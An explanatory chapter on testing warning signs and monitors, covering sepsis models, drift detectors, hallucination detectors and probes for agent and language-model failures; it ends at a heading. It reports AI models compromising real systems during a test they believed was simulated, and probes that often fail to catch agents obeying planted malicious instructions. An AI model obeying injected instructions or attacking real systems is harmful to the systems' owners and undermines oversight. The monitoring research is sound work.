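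In the extreme case, a model could copy the doctor by raising an alarm whenever the test was ordered. If the doctor was always right, the model would have an AUROC of 1 and its alarms would come long before the event, but always after the doctor's order.

This is close to what happened with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which updated its score every 20 minutes from the patient's electronic record. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers looked for the first sign that staff were responding to a possible infection, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

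They then scored the model three times, each time with less of the record:

| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model's PPV of 5% was about the same as the base rate, so doctors could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

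The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions, because an earlier cutoff also leaves less information about each patient. Yang and colleagues caution against reading such a difference as the contribution of human judgment. Whatever the cause, the low figure matters to a hospital that wants a warning before its staff suspect anything.

The second version of the model has done better, but the evidence is mixed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the hospital system. According to Yang and colleagues, the range fell only to 0.80–0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop under Sepsis-3, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only predictions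 made before the first lactate order.

They found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their version of Sepsis-3 sets the onset at the time of one of those same orders, so the onset already depended on what doctors did.

The official onset can also come well after doctors would act. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Dutta and colleagues measured a median lead of 3.4 hours over that onset at one threshold. Using the formula, the lead over human recognition is 3.4 − 7.0, or about −3.6 hours. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients,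 and clinicians reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than staff on a busy ward.

Nobody can observe when a person first becomes suspicious, so investigators have to use the earliest trace of that suspicion. People may write a note soon after they become suspicious, but they often write it late or not at all. A test order has a reliable timestamp, but the test may be routine. Treatment is a clear sign that someone has recognized the problem, but it usually comes even later. Yang and colleagues advise choosing one of these traces in advance and repeating the analysis with the others.

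A monitor that counts support tickets about a chatbot may predict the company's official incident reports very well, because users noticed the problem first. It could still be useful to engineers who don't read the tickets. Anyone claiming that the monitor gives early warning should therefore specify whether the warning is supposed to come before users, engineers or the company recognize the problem.

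### Failures that surface late or not at all

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 publicly documented incidents involving AI and other automated systems and judged that 19 of them (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours, ranging from 2 hours for infrastructure failures, such as overloaded servers, to 720 hours for failures of the evaluation system itself.

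The 53% is a rough figure. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents, and a second rater checked the category of failure for 20 of them. Five of the 19 silent incidents were evaluation failures, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Without that category, the share is still 45% (14 of 31).

Errors in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors treated the software's output as the truth. Anyone who had tested a warning sign against the Post Office's own records would have taken the faulty accounts as correct, and so counted accurate warnings as false alarms.

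Failures in training runs can go unnoticed too. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, that corrupted the training calculation while the error fell as expected. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Zhao and colleagues identified failures from the runs' logged measurements, so they could have counted a run with this kind of bug as healthy.

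Investigators can also miss failures that are discovered after they stop collecting outcomes. Bajaj gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which began to follow instructions differently in March 2023 without any announced update. No monitoring alert went off, and the change was discovered only about a week later, through reports on developer forums. An investigator who stopped collecting outcomes after three days would have missed it.

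Sometimes the transcript of a run can't show whether it failed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a simulation, breaking into a website may be what the test asks for. Here the same steps were a real attack, and the only way to tell the difference was to check the network settings.

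Finding such cases afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts by its July disclosure and eventually expanded the search to 481 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Missing failures can distort the results in different ways. In the running example, 100 of 10,000 runs fail, and the triple call appears in 80 of them and in 495 healthy runs. Suppose that another 50 runs also failed but nobody noticed, so the records count them as healthy:

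| | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 13.9% | 80% |
| If the triple call appeared in 40 of the 50 hidden failures | 20.9% | 80% |
| If it appeared in none of them | 13.9% | 53% |

In the middle row, the sign is better than it appears from the records, because 40 of the alarms recorded as false were correct. In the last row, it misses almost half of all failures. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot determine which is true by analyzing them further. The engineer can find out by examining a random sample of the runs recorded as healthy, both flagged and unflagged.

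### Incident databases as outcome records

Public incident databases are useful for checking a definition of failure, even if they don't provide a ready-made set of outcomes. Bajaj mentions two, the AI Incident Database, with more than 600 incidents at the time of writing, and the AIAAIC repository, which gives more regulatory context. If real incidents keep falling outside the definition, it is probably too narrow. The incident reports also show how failures came to light, which helps investigators decide how long to wait before they count a case as healthy.

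Incident reports can't supply most of what a test needs. For example, an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist. A tribunal found the airline liable, so the failure is well documented. But the decision doesn't record how many customers got correct answers, which is needed to calculate positive predictive value, or whether anything measurable about the chatbot had changed beforehand.

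The recorded cases also overrepresent severe failures, because minor ones rarely reach a court or a regulator. Bajaj found no well-documented public case in which the main failure was operational, such as a missing alert or an alarm that reached the wrong team. Such failures surely happen, but companies have little reason to publish them. Detection times are biased too, since they include only failures that somebody found. A waiting period based on the 72-hour median could be too short for up to half of the known incidents, and no database can show how long the undiscovered ones will take to find.

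A company that wants to test a warning sign needs its own records of the outcome and the sign's value for every case, including cases without a failure.

### An outcome definition for the repeated tool call

The claim about triple calls already names the failure (a submitted repair that fails the project's tests) and the period (from the third identical call to the end of the run). The engineer could settle the remaining choices like this:

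| Choice | Definition |
|---|---|
| Case | One run of one version of the agent on one bug |
| Who decides | A program that tests the repair after the run and never reads the agent's steps |
| Onset | The first edit that is still part of the submitted repair |
| Clock | Steps since the start of the run |
| Human recognition | The first comment or intervention by anyone following the run |
| Audit | After 30 days, engineers examine a random sample of repairs that passed, without knowing which runs had a triple call |

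The onset rule also works for successful runs, which gives them a comparable point in time. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of when the agent went wrong, which matters because a reviewer who read the steps would see the repeated calls and could be influenced by them.

Runs that end without a repair need a separate category. An agent that repeats itself until it runs out of steps never submits anything, so counting those runs as failures would make the sign part of the outcome again. (In the invented records, every run submitted a repair.) Runs that a person or program stopped early also need a separate category, because nobody knows how they would have ended. While collecting records, the engineer should switch off any component that halts repetitive runs, such as the one in OpenHands, because otherwise many of the runs that matter most will have no outcome.

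Under these rules, the agent that made its third identical call at step 12 and began its faulty repair at step 40 gave 28 steps of warning. If an engineer watching the run had already noted at step 10 that the agent was lost, the warning would have come 2 steps after human recognition, a lead of −2 steps. The 28 steps would then be the 30 steps between the engineer's note and the faulty repair, minus those 2.

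## Testing the sign on past records

Once investigators have defined the claim and the failure, the quickest test is to apply the warning sign to past cases whose outcomes they already know or can look up. This method, called retrospective validation, is quick because nobody has to wait for new failures. It also tends to make a sign look better than it will prove in use, so a lot depends on how investigators set up the test.

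### Running the test

A sound retrospective test has five steps:

1. Take every case from a stated period, including the healthy ones.
2. At each moment in a case, use only what someone could have known then.
3. Choose the sign and its threshold on one part of the records, then test them on another part, preferably a later one.
4. Compare the sign with trivial rules, such as picking cases at random or flagging the longest ones.
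5. Repeat the test on records from another setting, which is known as external validation.

Suppose the 10,000 agent runs in the running example are in date order. The engineer uses the first 5,000 to decide how many identical calls should raise an alarm, and three works best. The engineer then applies that rule to the last 5,000 runs, without changing anything:

| Runs | Failures flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
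|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 (used to choose the threshold) | 43 of 50 | 240 | 86% | 15.2% |
| Last 5,000 (used for the test) | 37 of 50 | 255 | 74% | 12.7% |
| All 10,000 | 80 of 100 | 495 | 80% | 13.9% |

The second row is the fair result, because the earlier figures of 80% and 13.9% include the runs the engineer used to pick the threshold. It is still imprecise, since it is based on only 50 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 60% to 84%, so the fall from 86% could be partly or wholly due to chance.

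The engineer had also required flagged runs to fail at least five times as often as comparable runs. For each of the 292 flagged runs in the test, the engineer finds a run on a similar task that had reached the same step without a triple call. If that run makes a triple call later, it stays in the comparison, because nobody could have known this at the time. Suppose 6 of the 292 comparison runs failed. Since 37 of the flagged runs failed, they failed about six times as often, which meets the requirement. But with so few failures in the comparison group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14. The ratio would have been about 46 if the engineer had compared the flagged runs with all the unflagged runs, many of which were short runs on easy tasks.

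### Why the results look too good

Anyone who tests enough signs will find one that seems to work by chance. A useless sign has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a statistical test at the 5% level, so about two of every 40 useless signs should pass (40 × 0.05 = 2). If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. An engineer who searched old logs for 40 patterns and reported only the best two could have a convincing result even if none of the patterns predicted failure.

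An engineer can run 40 tests without noticing, since five signs, each with four thresholds and two waiting periods, make 40 combinations. At a 5% significance level, some useless signs may pass by chance. Using separate records to retest the signs that passed removes most of this problem, because a useless sign has only a one in 20 chance of passing again. The engineer can instead divide the 5% by the number of tests, but at the resulting level of 0.125% will also miss more of the signs that work.

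Investigators can introduce hindsight when they choose which moments to score. Tuttle and colleagues explain that a common way to evaluate sepsis models is to take the highest score in the hours just before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method leaves out an alarm raised two days before onset, even though a nurse would have had to respond to it. In their study, patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise false alarms.

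A French study, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, used data from septic patients at the onset of sepsis and from patients without sepsis at random times. The researchers acknowledge that this favoured their model. An alternative is to give each patient without sepsis a pretend onset time, taken from a septic patient who had been in hospital for the same length of time.

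Information from later in the record can also leak into the test, as it did when the bearing detector's "normal" period depended on how long each bearing lasted. Filling gaps in the data can cause a much less obvious leak. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) filled gaps in hourly intensive care measurements with the patient's last earlier value or, if there was none, an average from the training data. Averaging the values on either side of each gap would have leaked later measurements into the model's input.

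Even a test without these faults shows only how well the sign works in the place the records came from. Do and colleagues took a model trained on American intensive care records and applied it unchanged to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Part of the fall may be due to how the outcome was identified, because the Berlin data lacked laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infections from long courses of antibiotics. The Berlin figure was lower still, at 0.61, when they scored one prediction per patient at a fixed time before onset instead of every hourly prediction.

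### Twenty years of hospital scores

Most tests of hospital early warning scores have had faults like these. Gerry and colleagues rated all 95 studies in their review at high risk of bias, meaning the methods could have distorted the results. The most common weakness was the analysis, where 93 of the 95 were at high risk. Many studies discarded patients with missing data, and many included too few patients who deteriorated. Among the external validations that reported this number, the median was 126, and a quarter had fewer than 35.

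Only about 15% of the 84 external validation studies checked calibration. Without that check, a hospital can't tell whether a score of 7 points means a 2% risk or a 20% risk. Eight of the scores had never been externally validated.

Experts developed three of the 34 scores by consensus alone, choosing the measurements and the points without fitting them to data. One of the three was NEWS, which researchers later validated externally in 40 of the studies. Whether a sign began as a group's opinion or with a large dataset doesn't determine whether it will pass a good test.

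A newer review is more favourable. Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, summarized 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. In emergency departments, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours, 0.86 within 48 hours, and 0.77 at any time in hospital. Pospíšil and colleagues judged the quality of the reviews but did not reassess the studies inside them, so their results don't resolve the criticisms from 2020, and flaws in those studies could still inflate the averages.

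*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* is a much better designed recent study. Researchers built a machine-learning score from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals, then tested it on about 1.8 million past admissions at 21 hospitals and compared it with three older scores, including NEWS.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital encounters. The machine-learning score eCARTv5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.895. NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, had 0.831. Epic's Deterioration Index, a proprietary model that many hospitals have bought, had about 0.80. A hospital that had tested only the Epic index might have been satisfied with 0.80, without knowing that a simpler score did better.

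### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had properly tested it. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

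At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, it flagged 843 and missed 1,709. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and its positive predictive value (PPV) was 12%. Since 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert nearly doubled the probability of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the septic patients, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. For the other septic patients it flagged, doctors had acted promptly without needing the model.

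Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's definition of sepsis, which came from billing codes. Both sets may therefore be correct, but hospitals wanted to predict the illness itself.

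Later tests suggest that the Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sets of hospital data, two of them from Michigan. The average AUROC was 0.65, and individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the same version in two county emergency departments in Houston. They used the same threshold, but the results depended heavily on how long after an alert they allowed for sepsis to appear:

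| | Michigan | Houston, within 6 hours | Houston, whole hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 38,455 | 145,885 | 145,885 |
| Share flagged | 18% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 12% | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The last column overstates how well the model warns of sepsis, because it counts alerts that came after the sepsis had begun. Among flagged patients with sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts came too late to be a warning. The six-hour sensitivity is also inflated, because it leaves out flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six hours. The model gave a timely alert for only 10% of all patients with sepsis.

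Ostermayer and colleagues included a simulated alert that fired at random. It had a sensitivity of 1.3% and a PPV of 0.4%, so the model did contain some information. But the random alert had almost the same specificity as the model (95.5% against 95.3%) and a similar chance of being right when it did not fire. Both figures are high for almost any alert that rarely fires and predicts a rare event.

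The Houston test could have made the model look more accurate than it was, because doctors saw the alerts. An alert might have prompted them to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could help create the outcome it was supposed to predict. Testing the model on records from a period when nobody saw the alerts would avoid this problem.

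Results vary so much between hospitals that even a good average does little to predict the result at another hospital. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, 22 studies of models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a pooled AUROC of 0.926, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would be expected to fall, was 0.685 to 0.986. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* advises each hospital to run its own test, even for the improved second version of Epic's model.

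### Whether drift alarms predict loss of accuracy

A model's accuracy can take months to measure. A bank, for example, may not learn that a loan was bad until the borrower stops paying. Many engineers therefore treat data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives, as a warning sign that accuracy is falling. But drift is only weakly correlated with actual loss of performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

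Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether the size of a shift in the data predicts how much worse road traffic forecasts become. They used two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. In each of three datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hour with quieter times, and one group of road sensors with another. They measured the size of each shift in three standard ways, then checked how much the forecasts worsened.

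In seven of the nine comparisons, the forecasts were at least as good after the shift as before it. In one, the error fell by 54.7%. The largest increase in error, up to 29%, occurred on weekends in the San Diego data, although this was the smallest of the three shifts in that dataset.

The reason lies in how these models treat their inputs. Before forecasting, they subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their spread, and afterwards they reverse both steps. If *f* is the forecast from readings *x*, then for any positive *a* and any *b*:

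f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

If every reading, past and future, rises by 100 vehicles, the forecast also rises by 100 and its error stays the same. But the Wasserstein-1 distance, a common drift measure, rises to 100, because it is the average amount by which readings have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance can therefore grow without limit while the error stays the same. When Bishi and colleagues added 1,000 to real readings, the error of Chronos-2 changed by less than 1%.

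Nine shifts in road traffic are a small sample, and the explanation applies only to models that rescale their inputs like this. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that compared whole datasets and found a correlation above 0.6 between the same distance and forecasting error. A measure might therefore help identify which datasets a model will perform poorly on, but fail to identify which changes within one dataset will make it perform worse.

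Drift monitors can also miss a real decline in a model's performance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. If fraudsters change their methods but their transactions look the same as before, a fraud model will get worse and the monitor won't detect it. In a simulation for *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers gradually weakened the link between an input and the outcome. The model's predictions got much worse, but none of three kinds of drift monitor reliably raised an alarm.

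Some drift detectors raise alarms when there is no drift. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five common detectors over 30 simulated days on which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, which is widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day. With 200 records a day, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the drift that Singh then introduced.

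Newer detectors are designed to flag only harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of data while still getting a set of known cases right. If the model can easily do both, the new data are probably unlike anything it handles well, and the detector raises an alarm. Across 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones.

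This approach is more promising because it tests whether accuracy fell. But for their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose one of the detector's settings using examples of the same shifts it had to detect. They note that their mathematical limit on false alarms doesn't cover this procedure. They also tested a version with fixed settings, which is closer to what an engineer would have to use.

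### Hallucination detectors under better labels

A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false. Researchers have proposed many detectors for this, most of which look for signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector on past answers, they must first know which answers were wrong. Many studies judged this with ROUGE, which scores how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

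For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), researchers repeated such tests on two models, Llama and Mistral, and had another AI model judge whether each answer was correct. On 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, the AI judge came much closer to human verdicts than ROUGE did. These are the average AUROCs of four detectors on three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, AI judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, AI judge |
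|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between repeated answers) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore (how much the model's internal activity varies between answers) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank (a related measure of internal activity) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

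The better labels changed which detector looked best. Under ROUGE, eRank came first for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral, but under the AI judge, semantic entropy came first for both. The largest single drop in AUROC was for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one set of questions. That is a drop of about 31% from the original AUROC. The paper's figure of 45.9% comes from dividing by the lower number instead.

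ROUGE made some detectors look better than they were because it penalizes long answers. Answers of more than about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) scored below the cutoff whether they were right or wrong, so they counted as hallucinations. EigenScore correlated strongly with answer length (0.83 and 0.89 in the two models), so it predicted those labels well. The researchers confirmed the problem by repeating sentences within the answers, which added no information but raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

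Length remained a strong baseline even with the better labels. When the models saw a few sample answers first, a rule based only on average length had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for EigenScore. For Llama, semantic entropy had a clearer lead over length, 0.77 to 0.72. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI models that describe chest X-rays, length alone reached 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two other features raised this only to 0.858.

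Some detectors pass this comparison. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and tested its detector within each group. The detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, and it outperformed an AI judge in all four groups. Length could not explain most of that performance, because the outputs in each group were of similar length.

### When a retrospective test is enough

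A good retrospective test can show that, in these records, cases with the sign later failed more often than similar cases without it. It also gives a first estimate of how many failures the sign catches and how many false alarms it raises, and shows whether the sign predicts failure better than a trivial rule. If the result holds in several settings, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

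A negative result can be more decisive than a positive one, because most of the faults described here make a sign look better than it is. If a sign does no better than a trivial rule in a test with plenty of failures and reliably recorded outcomes, it is rarely worth testing further. Before dropping it, investigators should rule out the faults that make a sign look worse, such as unrecorded failures or failures that people prevented after seeing the alarms.

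A positive result on past records is enough to justify using the sign on finished cases, or where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose the company has another 5,000 stored runs like those in the test, but nobody has checked the repairs. Engineers could read the 290 or so runs with a triple call and expect to find about 37 faulty repairs. They would have to read about 3,700 randomly chosen runs to find that many. If the sign were weaker than expected, they would have wasted some reading time.

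The same result isn't enough to let a program stop live runs. Over the last 5,000 runs, that program would have stopped 37 runs that failed and 255 that succeeded. The records can't show whether stopping the 37 would have led to better repairs, because nobody stopped them.

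## Weighing lead time against false alarms

A program that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would catch every failure with the longest possible lead time, but it would also flag all 9,900 healthy runs in the running example. A program that raised an alarm only after the failure had begun would give very few false alarms but no lead time. An engineer can usually set a warning sign between these extremes. For example, raising the alarm after two identical tool calls instead of three gives an earlier warning but flags more healthy runs.

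Neither lead time nor false-alarm rate means much alone. A lead time of 28 steps is impressive if 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm, but worthless if 95% do. To compare two signs on lead time, an engineer first has to set both to the same false-alarm rate.

### Fixing an alarm budget

An alarm budget is the largest share of healthy cases that an engineer will allow to raise an alarm. De Negri and colleagues built an evaluation procedure around it, called PREWARN, which works for any failure with a known onset:

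1. Choose the threshold on validation data, which are records kept apart from the final test. With a 5% budget, this means the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy cases raise an alarm.
2. Freeze the threshold and run the monitor on the test cases.
3. Report the share of failures that raised an alarm, the share of those first alarms that came before the onset, the median lead time, and the share of healthy test cases that raised an alarm.
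4. Report the same figures for random alarms with the same budget.

Monitors need to be compared with random alarms because an alarm can easily come before some failures by chance. Suppose every run lasts 50 steps and failures begin at step 40. A program that flags each step at random, with a probability of about 0.1%, will flag 5% of healthy runs. When it flags a failing run, the alarm will come before the onset about 78% of the time (39 of 50 steps), although the program uses no information about the run. A real monitor's alarms have to come before the onset in more than 78% of the failing runs it flags.

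The median lead time covers only the failures that raised an alarm, so it can rise when a monitor misses failures it would otherwise have caught late. The report should therefore give the share of failures caught alongside the median. For some failures, such as harmful content, a miss may do more harm than a false alarm, and De Negri and colleagues suggest holding the share of missed failures fixed instead.

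### Repetition loops in three language models

De Negri and colleagues applied the procedure to failures where a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They had three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, answer 3,630 prompts ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. An AI model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels on the test responses. These reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the failures but moved the starting point in 8% to 26% of them, depending on which model wrote the responses.

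The monitors were probes. A probe is a simple statistical model that reads the language model's internal activity at one of its layers and gives every token a score as the model produces it. These are the results for the cheapest kind of probe, with a 5% budget:

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Failures that raised an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
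| First alarms that came before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median lead time, in tokens | 172 | 137 | −108 |
| Healthy responses flagged | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The probes beat random alarms on all three models, though by much less on Mistral. A more compute-intensive kind of probe, which also involves retraining part of a copy of the language model, extended the median lead time to as much as 232 tokens on Apertus. On Mistral, this probe's median alarm still came after the onset.

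AUROC barely reflected these differences. The length-limit rule had an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the onset. Even random alarms scored 0.89 there, because failed responses always run to the limit and so give a random alarm more chances to fire than healthy ones do.

The contrast also appeared within a single model, Apertus. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer the probe read, but warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens just before the onset that the probe flagged.

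AUROC did not reflect this because it was calculated from only the highest score in each response, which usually came deep inside the loop. De Negri and colleagues showed how much this leaves out by rearranging the scores of three probes. When they kept only the highest score in each response, just 1% to 2% of first alarms came before the onset. When they instead shuffled the scores within each response, 95% to 96% did. AUROC stayed the same in both cases, although neither version is a usable monitor.

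The budget itself had a large effect on lead time. Here is the median first alarm of the cheap probes at three budgets:

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens after onset | 250 after | 300 after |
| 5% | 172 before | 137 before | 108 after |
| 10% | 253 before | 368 before | 57 after |

The Apertus probe thus gives early warning if false alarms are tolerable on 5% of healthy responses, but serves only as a detector if the limit is 1%. A claim about its lead time could be off by hundreds of tokens if it doesn't state the tolerated false-alarm rate.

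The warnings were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. When De Negri and colleagues applied the same thresholds to programming contests and medical questions, which they had kept out of the training data, the median alarm from the low-compute probes came after the onset in all three models. Fewer than 1% of healthy responses raised an alarm, so the thresholds were much stricter in practice than the intended 5% false-alarm rate. A looser threshold might have recovered some of the lost warning time.

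Some of the original warning may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a response was long. Simple measures of repeated text or the model's confidence did no better than length. None of them warned much more often than random alarms, since a loop becomes visible in the text only after its first cycle.

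### False alarms per check and per run

A budget of 5% can mean 5% of runs or 5% of the checks that a monitor makes during a run. If a monitor checks a healthy run *n* times, and each check has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a false-alarm probability *p* of 5% and the checks are independent, 23% of healthy runs will have at least one false alarm after 5 checks, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20. Checks on the same run are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower, though never below 5%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that engineers should therefore limit false alarms per unit of work that a false alarm disrupts, usually a whole task or run.

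Gao tested whether probes could predict if an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would carry it out. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted toward the false-alarm limit. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Two other probes, with thresholds set for a 10% limit, falsely flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of cases.

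The test had fewer failures than the 40 Gao had required in advance, so the zero is imprecise. It still shows how AUROC can mislead when the false-alarm budget is tight. AUROC averages over every threshold, while a 5% budget allows only the few at which healthy cases almost never raise an alarm.

A tight false-alarm budget also requires a minimum number of healthy cases. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* independent healthy cases. If more than 5% of all healthy cases would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of the *n* did is less than 0.95ⁿ. That bound falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59, so with fewer cases the engineer can't be 95% confident of staying within a 5% budget. A 10% budget requires 29 cases, and a 1% budget requires 299. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent healthy cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no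 threshold.

### The same sepsis scores counted three ways

The study of the second Epic Sepsis Model by Tuttle and colleagues shows what the unit of counting can do to a monitor that hospitals already use. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers treated 25 or more as an alert. They ran it at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, without showing the scores to staff, and then counted the results in different ways:

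| Method | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| One result per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| One result per prediction, with alerts muted for 8 hours after each alert | 0.53 | Not reported | Not reported |

The first row is the count by highest score described earlier. For the second, at every hour of each stay, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

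AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 because the hourly method counts alerts that came long before the sepsis as false, and gives every prediction the same eight hours to come true, however long the patient stayed.

PPV fell partly because sepsis is rarer in any eight-hour period than in a whole stay. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, and 72% of those cases began within 12 hours of admission. Most later predictions were for patients who were very unlikely to develop sepsis in the next eight hours, so alerts from those predictions were nearly always false.

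The last fall, to 0.53, leaves predictions barely better than guessing. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff don't see it repeatedly. Suppose a patient sets off an alert at 09:00 and develops sepsis at 18:00. Under an eight-hour limit, the alert counts as false because the sepsis came nine hours later. An alert at 12:00 would have been correct, but alerts for this patient are muted until 17:00. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened often, because patients who later develop sepsis tend to set off early false alerts.

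The gap between the first two rows depends on the hospital. In the test of the same model across four hospital systems, AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.85 per prediction.

### When people stop responding to alarms

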